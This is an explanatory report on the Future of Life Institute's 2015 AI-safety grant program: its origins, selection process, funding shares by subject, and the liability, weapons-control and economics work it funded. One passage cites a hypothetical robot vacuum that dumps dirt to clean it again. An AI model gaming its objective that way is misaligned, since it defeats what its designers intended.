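# Law, ethics and fairness projects in early AI existential-risk grant programs

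## The first funders of AI risk research and what law, ethics and fairness meant to them

Catastrophic-risk philanthropy is giving meant to lower the chance of events that could kill or permanently disempower much of humanity. Existential-risk giving is its strictest form. Artificial intelligence (AI) was a minor cause for these donors until January 2015, when Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small, largely volunteer nonprofit in Boston. FLI used the money to start the first large grant program on AI risk. Most of the grants went to computer scientists, but some paid for work on legal liability, autonomous weapons, codes of ethics for researchers and moral rules for machines.

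Many observers hold that later funders narrowed their portfolios to technical alignment (research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend) and frontier AI governance (law and policy aimed at the most capable AI models and their developers). Whether this was a narrowing depends on how broad the first program was and what its backers meant by law, ethics and fairness.

### Donors and recipients around 2015

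Two institutes did most of the work in the field before Musk's gift. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California did mathematical research on keeping smarter-than-human AI safe. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was where the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a machine far more capable than people could cause human extinction if its goal were badly chosen. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview of the field from a donor's point of view, lists MIRI's 2014 revenue as $1,237,557 and FHI's 2013 budget as about $1 million. FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge were too new to have figures. Musk's gift was more than four times MIRI's annual revenue and FHI's annual budget combined.

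Donors were scarce too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had helped found both the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. The latter's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists Musk and Open Philanthropy, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as sources of the roughly $7 million in awards. Open Philanthropy later built its own AI program.

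GiveWell's staff wrote in their overview that a philanthropist could pay for technical research on making advanced systems robust and predictable, for research in law, ethics, economics and policy, or for education about such work. They considered it premature to campaign for regulation, because nobody yet understood the risks or the policy options well. They guessed that technical research was especially unlikely to lead to regulation, which gave a cautious donor one more reason to fund computer scientists first. But they also expected careful thought about policy to make bad regulation less likely, so their caution about regulation was not an argument against funding legal research.

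### The Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and the gift

The grant program came out of a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI organised it, Tallinn paid for it, and 79 people took part, including academic computer scientists, economists, lawyers and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. No journalists attended, and participants needed permission to repeat each other's remarks.

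Law had a substantial place in the conference programme, which is preserved in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave one of the four opening talks. The whole last morning was devoted to the legal framework for autonomous systems. Speakers included Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgment, Heather Roff, a scholar of the ethics of robotic weapons, and David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown. Google's general counsel was also on the panel. The session was scheduled for three hours, the same as the one in which Musk, Tallinn and Bostrom discussed an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI systems improving themselves.

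*Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2015, lists three main results of the conference: an open letter, a research priorities document and Musk's gift. The institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is only a few paragraphs long and does not contain the word "extinction". Its signatories recommended more research on making capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and they described that research as interdisciplinary, involving law, economics and philosophy as well as computer security. More than 8,000 people signed, including Stephen Hawking and the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. GiveWell could not tell how many of them meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI. The broad wording probably helped attract signatures, but it also makes the letter weak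 evidence of what any one signatory wanted funders to do.

*Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reported that Musk announced his gift on 15 January and gave the letter as his reason. The same day, CSER (2015) wrote that FLI would give most of the money to technical AI research and the rest to work involving fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

### The law and ethics part of the research priorities document

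The document attached to the letter gave the details. Its published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), divides the work into short-term and long-term priorities. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey worked at FHI, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and FLI's president. The short-term half has three parts: economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The law and ethics part lists five topics and adds two questions about policy. Much of it follows the San Juan session closely, including the references, which include articles by Vladeck, Calo and Roff.

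The first topic is liability for self-driving cars. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". Today a human driver is usually liable for a crash, but if software were driving, the manufacturer would be the obvious defendant. A liability rule that makes sense for each crash could then discourage a technology that saves lives overall. Russell and colleagues asked which legal framework would avoid this, and whether AI needs its own law or can be handled under existing software and internet law. They also mentioned Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission, which would bring technical expertise into government.

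These are questions about accountability, the arrangements by which someone must explain, answer for or pay for what an AI system does.

The next topic is machine ethics, research on building moral rules or moral judgment into AI systems. The document raises the question of how an autonomous vehicle should weigh a small probability of injuring a person against the near-certainty of a large material cost. It leaves the answer open, and also raises the questions of how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should involve the public in settling the trade-off and whether it calls for a national standard.

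Russell and colleagues give the most space to autonomous weapons. They ask whether such weapons can comply with humanitarian law. If governments were to ban them, they ask whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a treaty and enforce the ban. If governments allow them, they ask what counts as "meaningful human control". They also worry that such weapons might make leaders more willing to fight, or might start wars by accident.

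In the draft of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* dated 23 January 2015, this passage concerns how to fit the weapons into the chain of command so that responsibility and liability "be distributed". In the published text, both are to "remain associated with specific human actors". These aims can conflict, because if a commander, an operator and a manufacturer each hold a share of the responsibility, there may in practice be nobody to answer for an unlawful killing. The later wording is meant to rule that out. The published text also adds a question about whether oppressors or terrorists would favour such weapons.

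The last two topics are privacy and professional ethics. The first concerns how the right to privacy should apply once AI can interpret what surveillance cameras, phone lines and emails collect. The second concerns what part computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of their own field. FLI left professional ethics out of the examples in its call for proposals, the *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), but it then funded a project on a code of ethics for AI research. On policy, Russell and colleagues asked which policies deserve study and how to judge them. The criteria they suggested included enforceability, the ability to reduce risk and the ability to avoid stifling desirable technology.

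The text does not discuss discrimination or use the words "bias", "discrimination" or "fairness". The nearest passage, in the economics part, is a warning that automation could widen gaps in income and that the disparity "may fall disproportionately along lines of race, class, and gender". This concerns people who lose work to machines, not people denied a loan, a job or bail because of a machine's score. The same sentence appears under economics in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, FLI's longer companion list.

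The document's structure matters as much for what came later. Its long-term half has sections on verification, validity, security and control, all terms from computer science, but none on law and ethics. Law appears there only as an example of how hard it is to tell a machine what people value. Nobody could turn an entire body of law into a goal for a machine to maximise, and a literal version would work badly because legislators rely on judges to interpret their words case by case. A donor who cared only about the long-term half could have taken a purely technical agenda from it.

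*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) offered another way to absorb the legal questions. It suggested that the law and ethics section "can be viewed as addressing multistakeholder delegation problems", in which several people or groups with different wishes hand tasks to AI systems. This framing keeps the question of whose wishes count, but it has less obvious room for courts, damages and treaties, which made up much of the 2015 list.

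### Fairness research in 2015

Fairness research studies whether automated decisions treat people or groups unjustly, and how to prevent it. In 2015 it was a small field with few dedicated donors. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt had organised the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in December 2014 at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and a second followed in July 2015. The field already had technical results. In 2012, for instance, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had proposed that a fair classifier should treat similar individuals similarly; the hard part is then deciding who counts as similar. An FLI volunteer, Richard Mallah, helped to organise a related symposium on the societal impacts of machine learning at NIPS in 2015. But Russell and colleagues did not name Barocas or Hardt among the people they thanked for their input, though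 they did name Calo and Roff. The document's gap on fairness may be due more to who was in San Juan than to any decision against the subject.

### Eight subject categories, and a project that fits two of them

Comparing the 2015 program with later ones requires a fixed set of headings, with each grant under only one. The examples below are titles from the award list in the Future of Life Institute's annual report.

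| Subject category | What belongs in it | Example from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Making systems reliable, secure and controllable; technical alignment | "Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems" |
| Machine ethics | Building moral rules or moral judgment into systems | "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence" |
| Law and accountability | Legal rules, and who must explain, answer or pay | "Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents" |
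| Research conduct | How AI researchers should behave | "Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research" |
| Economics | Jobs, wages and markets | "Optimal Transition to the AI Economy" |
| Fairness | Unjust treatment of people or groups by automated decisions | None, by title |
| Policy and forecasting | What governments and institutions could do; predictions about AI | "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence" |
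| Education | Courses, summer schools and outreach | "Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition" |

The table has no separate row for frontier AI governance. For example, a study of when the developer of a powerful model must pay damages goes under law and accountability, and a proposal for a licensing agency goes under policy and forecasting.

The hardest boundary to draw is between technical safety and machine ethics. Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, received $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute in 2015 for the project *Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning*. A planning algorithm searches through possible sequences of actions for one that reaches a goal. Weld argued that such algorithms could not recognize harm or tell good side effects from bad ones, and he proposed to develop representations and algorithms that would let them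 do so.

This is machine ethics by its title and stated aim, but a planner that does damage on the way to its goal is also a clear failure of what Russell and colleagues called validity, one of their computer science headings. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its dirt and cleans it up again. They began their computer science section with a 1994 remark by Weld and Oren Etzioni about the need to make autonomous agents safe.

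Whether Weld's grant counts as machine ethics affects that category's share of the $6,704,830 that FLI awarded across 37 grants. Suppose the category already includes the two other grants whose titles fit it best, Vincent Conitzer's $200,000 for building ethics into AI and Francesca Rossi's $275,000 for ethical principles in collective decisions. Together they make $475,000, or 7 percent of the money. Adding Weld's $200,000 brings the category to $675,000, or 10 percent, an increase of more than two-fifths.

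This report classifies Weld's grant as machine ethics because he promised to give planners a concept of harm, which they lacked. This choice makes the 2015 program look broader, and so makes any later narrowing look larger. It could also distort the comparison over time, because a funder who paid for the same work ten years later under the name of alignment would appear to have stopped funding machine ethics.

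## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants: the call, the selection and the money

Weld's application was one of almost 300 that FLI received. FLI published its request for proposals, a public call stating what it would fund and how it would choose, on 22 January 2015, a week after Musk announced his gift. FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives 1 March as the deadline for short first proposals, 17 May for full ones and 1 July for the announcement of the winners. FLI planned to award about $6 million of the $10 million in this round and spend the rest on whichever areas turned out best.

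### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered two kinds of grant. Project grants, of about $100,000 to $500,000, would fund a small team for up to three years. Centre grants, of about $500,000 to $1.5 million, would fund a new research centre, which could pass some of the money on to other groups. FLI wanted centres only for AI policy, including forecasts of how AI would develop. A law professor could apply for a project grant, but could hope for a centre grant only by presenting the centre as a policy centre.

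The call was open to any project that aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable, even if FLI had not listed its topic. FLI grouped its example topics under computer science, law and ethics, economics, and education and outreach. The law and ethics examples came from the research priorities document.

Among eligible proposals, FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its current abilities. Applicants could either write about advanced AI directly or choose a present-day problem whose solution would probably be a first step towards solving a long-term one. The second option allowed for legal work on questions such as how a court should decide who pays for a self-driving car's crash, a simple version of a question that will become harder as machines become more capable.

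The project summaries that the Future of Life Institute published with the awards differ in how much they emphasize advanced AI. Peter Asaro of the New School in New York, who proposed to study liability, wrote of artificial agents that would "supersede current capabilities", which is nearly the wording of the call. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, planned a code of research ethics focused on medicine, vehicles and automated trading, and added that it might also help with the risks of research into superintelligence. Heather Roff instead described the link between AI and weapons as "a pressing issue now". She also received a grant, so the reviewers evidently did not require applicants to discuss superintelligence.

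FLI also meant its grants to "complement, not supplement" conventional funding. It expected a good candidate for one of them to be, in general, a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation, the US military's research agency DARPA or a company's research budget. A funder that follows this rule should leave a subject once ordinary funders take it up, so a later fall in its spending on legal research, for example, could mean that other funders had begun to support the work rather than that the original funder had lost interest.

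A funder with unusual aims also attracts people who relabel what they already do. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called this "fishing for money" in its answers to applicants' questions in *An International Request for Proposals*, and promised to reject such proposals and stop paying for any it had funded by mistake. It may not have caught them all. Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that they had become somewhat more concerned about projects that were nominally about AI safety but in practice continued work the researchers would have done anyway. If that happened often, some of FLI's technical safety money paid for ordinary computer science.

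The institute said that each field's share of the money would depend on the number and quality of applications. Its very rough expectation was 50 percent for computer science, 20 percent for policy, 15 percent for law, ethics and economics together, and 15 percent for education.

### How the institute chose

An initial proposal was 300 to 500 words long, with a rough budget and a CV. Applicants needed no academic credentials and, at this stage, no institution. FLI kept the names of its outside reviewers secret but described those in the first round as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors. It would invite at most one full proposal from each applicant.

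Full proposals could be up to 15 pages long, or 20 for a centre, and included a detailed budget and the names of three referees. Outside experts reviewed them, and a panel met in late June to rank them and set the amounts. Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000 to the grants, also took part in the selection. The criterion was expected benefit per dollar, which covered scientific merit, the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding, the applicant's qualifications and the cost.

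FLI had promised a panel of "scientists in the relevant fields". Open Philanthropy later reported that the panel's composition worried some applicants, but didn't give their reasons. The panelists' names were confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many lawyers or ethicists helped decide the final ranking.

FLI set no maximum budget, but it warned that an inflated one could make a proposal uncompetitive. After the first round it told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although $100,000 was the bottom of the range it had advertised. Ten of the 32 project awards were below that figure, and the largest, to Stuart Russell, was $342,727. Open Philanthropy thought that the pressure on budgets, together with the long proposals, might have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw between rounds. It suggested this might be why deep learning,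 the neural network method behind most of today's AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Budget pressure probably did less harm to legal scholars and philosophers, who can do a lot with a modest salary and a few workshops.

The terms of Musk's gift required FLI to spend the $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants asked for equal yearly amounts, so every one-year or two-year project left money unspent in the later years. Some applicants stretched their budgets over a longer period to fit this schedule.

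The Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid the grants to the recipients' institutions from a fund that the institute advised. Recipients reported every year, and a committee could then renew a grant in full, cut it, raise it or end it. Even a three-year grant therefore reached its recipient as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder to plan and hire. The published amounts are those the institute recommended in July 2015, and may differ from what each project finally received.

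### Where the money went

The Future of Life Institute's *Making a Difference Annual Report* lists 32 project grants, one centre grant and four grants for conferences and education. They fall into the eight subject categories as follows.

| Subject category | Grants | Recipients | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 22 | Named in a separate table below | $3,356,833 | 50.1% |
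| Policy and forecasting | 4 | Bostrom $1,500,000; Cotton-Barratt $119,670; Baum $100,000; Grace $49,310 | $1,768,980 | 26.4% |
| Machine ethics | 3 | Rossi $275,000; Conitzer $200,000; Weld $200,000 | $675,000 | 10.1% |
| Research conduct | 2 | Wallach $180,000; Wooldridge $125,000 | $305,000 | 4.5% |
| Law and accountability | 2 | Roff $136,918; Asaro $116,974 | $253,892 | 3.8% |
| Education | 2 | Salamon $111,757; Steinhardt $88,050 | $199,807 | 3.0% |
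| Economics | 2 | Webb $76,318; Vardi $69,000 | $145,318 | 2.2% |
| Fairness | 0 | None | $0 | 0% |
| Total | 37 | | $6,704,830 | 100% |

(The rounded shares add up to 100.1.)

Law and accountability, research conduct and economics together received $704,210, or 10.5 percent of the money. Adding machine ethics brings the total to $1,379,210, or 20.6 percent. These fields received a larger share of the number of grants, 6 of 37 without machine ethics and 9 of 37 with it. The difference arises because grants for law, conduct and economics averaged only about $117,000, compared with about $153,000 for technical safety and $225,000 for machine ethics.

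Most of the policy and forecasting money went to Bostrom's joint Oxford and Cambridge policy centre, which received $1.5 million, the most that FLI had offered for a centre. The three other awards in the category, for forecasting and strategy, made up about 5 percent of all the grant money that did not go to Bostrom's centre. In her project, AI Impacts, Katja Grace tried to estimate when machines might match people. Seth Baum wanted to model the routes by which someone might build superintelligence, and Owen Cotton-Barratt wanted to model the benefits of different kinds of safety work.

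FLI has given inconsistent totals. The annual report gives $7.1 million in some places and $7 million in another. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, wrote "about $7M", and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, its current page on the program, gives $6.5 million. None of these matches the sum of the 37 published amounts. The higher figure may come from adding Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 to the $6 million that Musk's gift allowed, for a total of about $7.2 million, and the lower one may reflect grants that FLI later cut or ended. Both explanations are guesses. The choice of total hardly affects the comparison, since the share for law, conduct and economics would be 9.9 percent of $7.1 million or 10.8 percent of $6.5 million.

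FLI's call listed machine ethics as an example under law and ethics, but the three people who won machine ethics grants, Rossi, Conitzer and Weld, are computer scientists who proposed to build software. Whether FLI gave law and ethics more or less than it had expected depends on whether those grants are counted in that category.

| Heading in the call | Expected | Actual, with machine ethics under law and ethics | Actual, with machine ethics under computer science |
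|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 50.1% | 60.1% |
| Policy | 20% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 20.6% | 10.5% |
| Education | 15% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Under the institute's own headings, law, ethics and economics received a larger share than planned, but the share was smaller than planned if it includes only work by lawyers, philosophers and economists. Education fell far short of its planned share in either case. FLI's annual report groups Wendell Wallach's workshops on responsible innovation and Moshe Vardi's summit on work with the education grants, but counting them there would bring education to only 6.7 percent and leave law, conduct and economics with just 6.8 percent.

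These figures are a low baseline for judging whether later funders narrowed their portfolios. Projects on law in the strict sense, meaning who is liable for a machine and who must control a weapon, received less than 4% of the money in 2015. A later funder could match that with a couple of modest grants. Most of the program's apparent breadth comes from machine ethics and from one large policy centre. The centre's stated subject was the long-term impact of powerful AI, which was already close to what people now call frontier AI governance.

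None of the 37 grants was for work on fairness, and none of their titles contains the word "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination". In the project summaries, "bias" refers to errors in human thinking, as in the proposal by Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality to train AI students to reason better about risk. Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne listed credit risk among the uses of machine learning that worried him. He was concerned that people might manipulate the system with false data, and did not raise the possibility that it might treat borrowers unfairly.

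### The technical grants, and some that could go elsewhere

The technical half of the program ranged from mathematical proofs about software to theories of superintelligent agents.

| Recipient | Subject, in brief | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Learning what people want by watching them | $342,727 |
| Percy Liang | Detecting when a system's assumptions no longer hold | $255,160 |
| Stefano Ermon | Reasoning about probabilities with guaranteed accuracy | $250,000 |
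| Benja Fallenstein | Mathematical foundations for aligning very capable AI | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans | Inferring preferences from people who plan imperfectly | $227,212 |
| Thomas Dietterich | Acting cautiously in situations nobody foresaw | $200,000 |
| David Parkes | Incentives for large numbers of interacting AI systems | $200,000 |
| Andre Platzer | Proving that AI in cars, aircraft and robots is safe | $200,000 |
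| Manuela Veloso | Robots that explain their decisions | $200,000 |
| Michael Wellman | Dangers of trading algorithms for the financial system | $200,000 |
| Bas Steunebrink | Keeping self-modifying systems within set limits | $196,650 |
| Brian Ziebart | Avoiding overconfident predictions in new conditions | $134,247 |
| Fuxin Li | Estimating when an image-recognition network is wrong | $121,642 |
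| Alex Aiken | Formal proofs that statistical programs are correct | $100,813 |
| Long Ouyang | Programs that a computer writes from a user's examples | $99,750 |
| Benjamin Rubinstein | Testing learning systems against attackers | $98,532 |
| Seth Herd | Whether brain-like motives stay stable as a system learns | $98,400 |
| Paul Christiano | Systems that act as a human overseer would have chosen | $50,000 |
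| Adrian Weller | AI agents that police other AI agents | $50,000 |
| Ramana Kumar | Software for agents that reason about changing themselves | $36,750 |
| Bart Selman | What complexity theory implies about superhuman AI | $24,950 |
| Kaj Sotala | Teaching AI systems human-like moral concepts | $20,000 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted to study how automated trading could destabilise markets and to design market rules and monitoring to prevent that. His grant is here because he was looking for weaknesses in a technical system and ways to repair them, but it could reasonably be counted as economics. That would raise the combined share of law, conduct and economics from 10.5 to 13.5 percent.

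The larger doubt is about how to classify the projects on learning human values, for which Russell, Evans and Sotala received $589,939 in total. Learning what a person wants does not require judging whether they are right to want it, so this report counts this work separately from machine ethics. The distinction is clear enough for Russell and Evans but weaker for Sotala, who wanted to teach machines the concepts people use to express moral values. If all three projects counted as machine ethics, that category's share would rise to 18.9 percent, and the combined share of machine ethics, law, conduct and economics would be 29.4 percent.

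Veloso's project is another borderline case. It would enable a robot to explain itself, which would help anyone who has to hold its operator to account, but it would not require anyone to make the robot do so. Selman's grant could count as forecasting, since he hoped to predict how quickly AI might pass human level, but it is too small to matter.

Every one of these changes would make the 2015 program look less technical.

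### The applications that failed

Applicants asked for about $105 million in total, roughly sixteen times what FLI awarded, and about one in eight succeeded. The average request was around $350,000 and the average award about $181,000, or $145,000 without Bostrom's centre. Part of that gap must come from applicants for centres, who could ask for up to $1.5 million each. The rest probably reflects the advice to keep budgets low and a decision to fund more projects with smaller grants.

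The rejected proposals are not public, and Open Philanthropy, whose staff read many of them, said it could not share them. Without them, the shares of funding don't show whether the panel disfavored law and accountability. If the subject made up 4 percent of the money requested, the panel treated it about as well as any other, but if it made up 20 percent, the panel declined to fund most of it.

The absence of fairness projects has the same two possible explanations. The call was open to any project that would make AI more beneficial, so a study of discriminatory lending software was eligible. But FLI did not list the subject among its examples, and some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they could not tell which research qualified, so quite possibly nobody applied with a fairness project.

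### The two economics grants

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), recipients published more than 40 academic works in the first year and a half, and the grants paid for 15 workshops and 5 courses. These totals cover the whole program, so they don't show how the smaller subjects fared. The two economics grants took longer to produce results.

Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford, received $76,318 to work out which taxes and subsidies would best help a country through the shift to a fully automated economy. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Webb*, he started from the problem that as machines replace more workers, a government may have to raise taxes on people who still earn to support those who do not, but such taxes discourage the effort on which further progress depends.

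In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019), the paper in which he thanked FLI and no other funder, Webb took up the different question of which jobs AI can do. He extracted verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in official descriptions of each occupation. An occupation scored high if its tasks resembled what inventors were patenting. By this measure, high-wage jobs were the most exposed to AI, middle-wage jobs to software and low-wage jobs to robots. Men's jobs were more exposed than women's to all three. Webb stressed that he had measured only what the technology could do, not whether employers had adopted it. The study shows the risk of classifying grants by title, though this one would count as economics either way. Of the program's work, it also comes closest to addressing the priorities document's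 concern about who would lose from automation.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. He wanted policymakers to attend, so he postponed it twice. *Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work* (Vardi, 2017) explains that he moved it from 2016 to spring 2017 because the presidential election would keep Washington busy, and then to the autumn because of conflict between Democrats and Republicans. He was still unsure whether the summit should concentrate on policy or on the harm automation was doing to workers, and thought it should concentrate on policy only if most people already accepted that the harm was happening.

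The Computing Research Association's *Summit on Technology and Jobs* (2017) records that the event took place on 12 December 2017, with a morning on the challenge and an afternoon on the policy response. The speakers included the economist Andrew McAfee, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Michael Hicks of Ball State University, who talked about communities vulnerable to automation and trade. FLI was by then one of thirteen sponsors, alongside Google, Microsoft Research and several professional societies for computer scientists.

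## Four 2015 grants on liability, autonomous weapons and research conduct

Four of the 2015 grants funded work on law and professional ethics. Peter Asaro and Heather Roff studied who is responsible for what a machine does, while Michael Wooldridge and Wendell Wallach studied how the people who build machines should behave. The four grants totaled $558,892, about 8 percent of the program.

### Asaro and the liability problem

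Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School, received $116,974. In the project description published by the Future of Life Institute, *Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents*, he promised a book with his theory and recommendations for policymakers. He instead published a short conference paper, *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016).

Asaro began by explaining why governments have usually managed to regulate machines. A machine's operator can stop it, and lawmakers can change how people use it with the threat of damages or prison. Asaro called human control a "kill switch" and human responsibility a "policy lever". Both weaken as machines do more without supervision.

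The first difficulty is unpredictability. A manufacturer must normally foresee the likely harms of its product. To decide what was foreseeable, courts consider whether the manufacturer knew of the problem, whether a reasonable person would have expected it, and whether standard industry practice would have revealed it. A program that keeps learning after it is sold changes in response to data its maker never saw, so the answer to all three questions may be no.

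Asaro thought courts could handle unpredictability if it were the only problem, by holding whoever introduced it liable. But an autonomous system also takes the place of the person a court would otherwise blame. If someone uses a hammer as a weapon, the victim sues the attacker, not the hammer's maker. When software acts on its own, there may be no attacker to sue, and the victim cannot sue the software because it is not a legal person.

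Asaro's January 2017 slides, *Regulation and the Liability Problem for Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, distinguished causal, legal and moral agency. Roughly, causal agency is the ability to bring about an effect, legal agency is the ability to have legal duties, and moral agency is the ability to deserve blame. A competent adult has all three, but a machine has only causal agency. This matters most in criminal law, where a prosecutor generally has to prove intent, or a risk so foreseeable that ignoring it was criminally negligent. A machine has no intentions, and its makers and users may not have foreseen the harm.

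Asaro mentioned an art project in which a shopping program bought illegal goods on the darknet, a hidden part of the internet. Suppose a woman tells a commercial version of the program to find cheap sleeping pills. It has learned from earlier orders that unlicensed sellers charge less, so it buys a prescription drug from one of them. Her brother takes the pills and becomes seriously ill. Neither she nor the company behind the program intended the illegal purchase, so a prosecutor might be able to charge only the seller. The brother can still sue for damages, but his chances depend on the rule the court applies.

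In a negligence claim, he would have to prove that his sister or the company failed to take reasonable care. His sister made an ordinary request, and the company would argue that it could not have predicted what the program would learn. That defence gets weaker with every publicised case, so the liability problem is worst for the first victims of a new kind of harm. After the art project, a court might already regard illegal purchases as foreseeable.

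Under product liability, the plaintiff would have to show that the program was defective. American courts often don't also require proof of carelessness, but he would still have to explain why a program that found a bargain, as it was designed to do, was defective. He could argue that a safe design would have blocked unlicensed sellers. If the court found several parties liable, joint and several liability would let him collect the whole sum from the richest of them, probably the company. Asaro expected this rule to lead manufacturers to prevent customers from modifying their products. He also pointed out that hobbyists and open-source programmers seldom have enough money to compensate anyone.

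Strict liability would suit the brother best, because the company would have to pay even if it had done nothing wrong, just as a tiger's keeper must pay for any harm the tiger does after escaping. Asaro objected that companies would then face a large and uncertain risk, which would delay useful products and mean that only rich firms could afford to sell them. He also thought it unjust to make people liable for risks they can neither understand nor control. Other scholars had proposed treating some AI systems as wild animals and others as domesticated ones, with strict liability only for the wild ones. Asaro doubted that anyone could tell whether a system that keeps changing still counted as domesticated.

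Asaro's case against strict liability rests on his prediction that it would deter some companies, while large firms would remain in the market. The early evidence was mixed. Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Peter Asaro* that Volvo and other large carmakers intended to accept strict liability for self-driving cars. The risk therefore did not deter every company, but Volvo is the kind of large firm that Asaro expected to remain.

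It is also debatable how much of the problem was new. David Vladeck, who spoke in San Juan, had written in *Machines Without Principals* (2014) that existing machines, however sophisticated, are instruments of people or companies, whom courts can hold responsible. He expected the law to have difficulty only with fully autonomous machines. The shopping program is between these cases, since a court could plausibly call it the sister's instrument or the company's.

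Asaro rejected a ban on autonomous systems because it would sacrifice their benefits. He also rejected simply tolerating the harm they cause, because that would leave victims without compensation and eventually turn the public against AI. He wanted lawyers and philosophers to rethink agency and liability instead, but admitted that it was "not yet clear how this might work". Making AI systems legal persons would not help much in the near term, because a court would have to decide whether the defendant was one copy of a program or all of them, and then find a way to punish it.

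Asaro was more definite about weapons. Carmakers at least try to make their products safe, and their victims can sue, but a civilian whom an autonomous weapon wrongly attacks has no real legal recourse, and war crimes require intent. He therefore wanted to prohibit machines from deciding to use lethal force. In his slides, he extended this to the police. Officers mostly use lethal force in self-defence, a justification that a robot lacks. A robot would also have to judge whether a suspect intended to hurt somebody.

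No book from the grant seems to have appeared. Peter Asaro's New School faculty page lists the three-year project as complete, while his undated profile at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes him as still writing a book about robotics and ethics. The faculty page also lists a 2019 article on predictive policing. That subject is closer to fairness research than anything he had promised FLI, but the article may be unrelated to the grant.

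The project covered systems that already existed, such as self-driving cars and shopping programs, as well as future machines with purposes of their own. The law has since moved towards the stricter liability that Asaro doubted. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

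### Roff, Moyes and human control over weapons

Roff received $136,918 through Arizona State University for a project with Article 36, a British disarmament organisation. She promised a definition of "meaningful human control" over weapons and a free database of weapon systems, and Article 36 was to bring the results to diplomats. They did all of this within about a year and a half.

Military officials often promise that a human will always be "in the loop". In an interview for *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016), Roff called this idea unhelpful, because some person always decides to use a weapon. If that one decision at the start were enough, almost any weapon would count as having a human in the loop. The alternative is an aircraft that leaves its hangar and goes to war by its own decision. Britain's defence ministry calls this the Empty Hangar Problem, and nobody expects it to happen.

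Article 36 had coined the phrase "meaningful human control" before the grant, and several governments had adopted it without settling what it meant. Roff and Richard Moyes, the organisation's managing partner, tried to define it in a briefing paper for United Nations delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016). They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation, does not really have control.

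They derived four elements of control from these premises. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users must have accurate information about the result they want, the weapon and the place where they will use it. A person must act while that information is still current and be able to intervene in time. Identifiable people must face consequences if something goes wrong.

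Roff and Moyes's standard is demanding because it applies these elements to each individual attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions for civilians. From this, Roff and Moyes inferred that a person must make a legal judgment about every attack at the tactical level, the lowest level of command at which the law requires one. A general's approval of the whole campaign does not meet this requirement, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next until a person orders it to.

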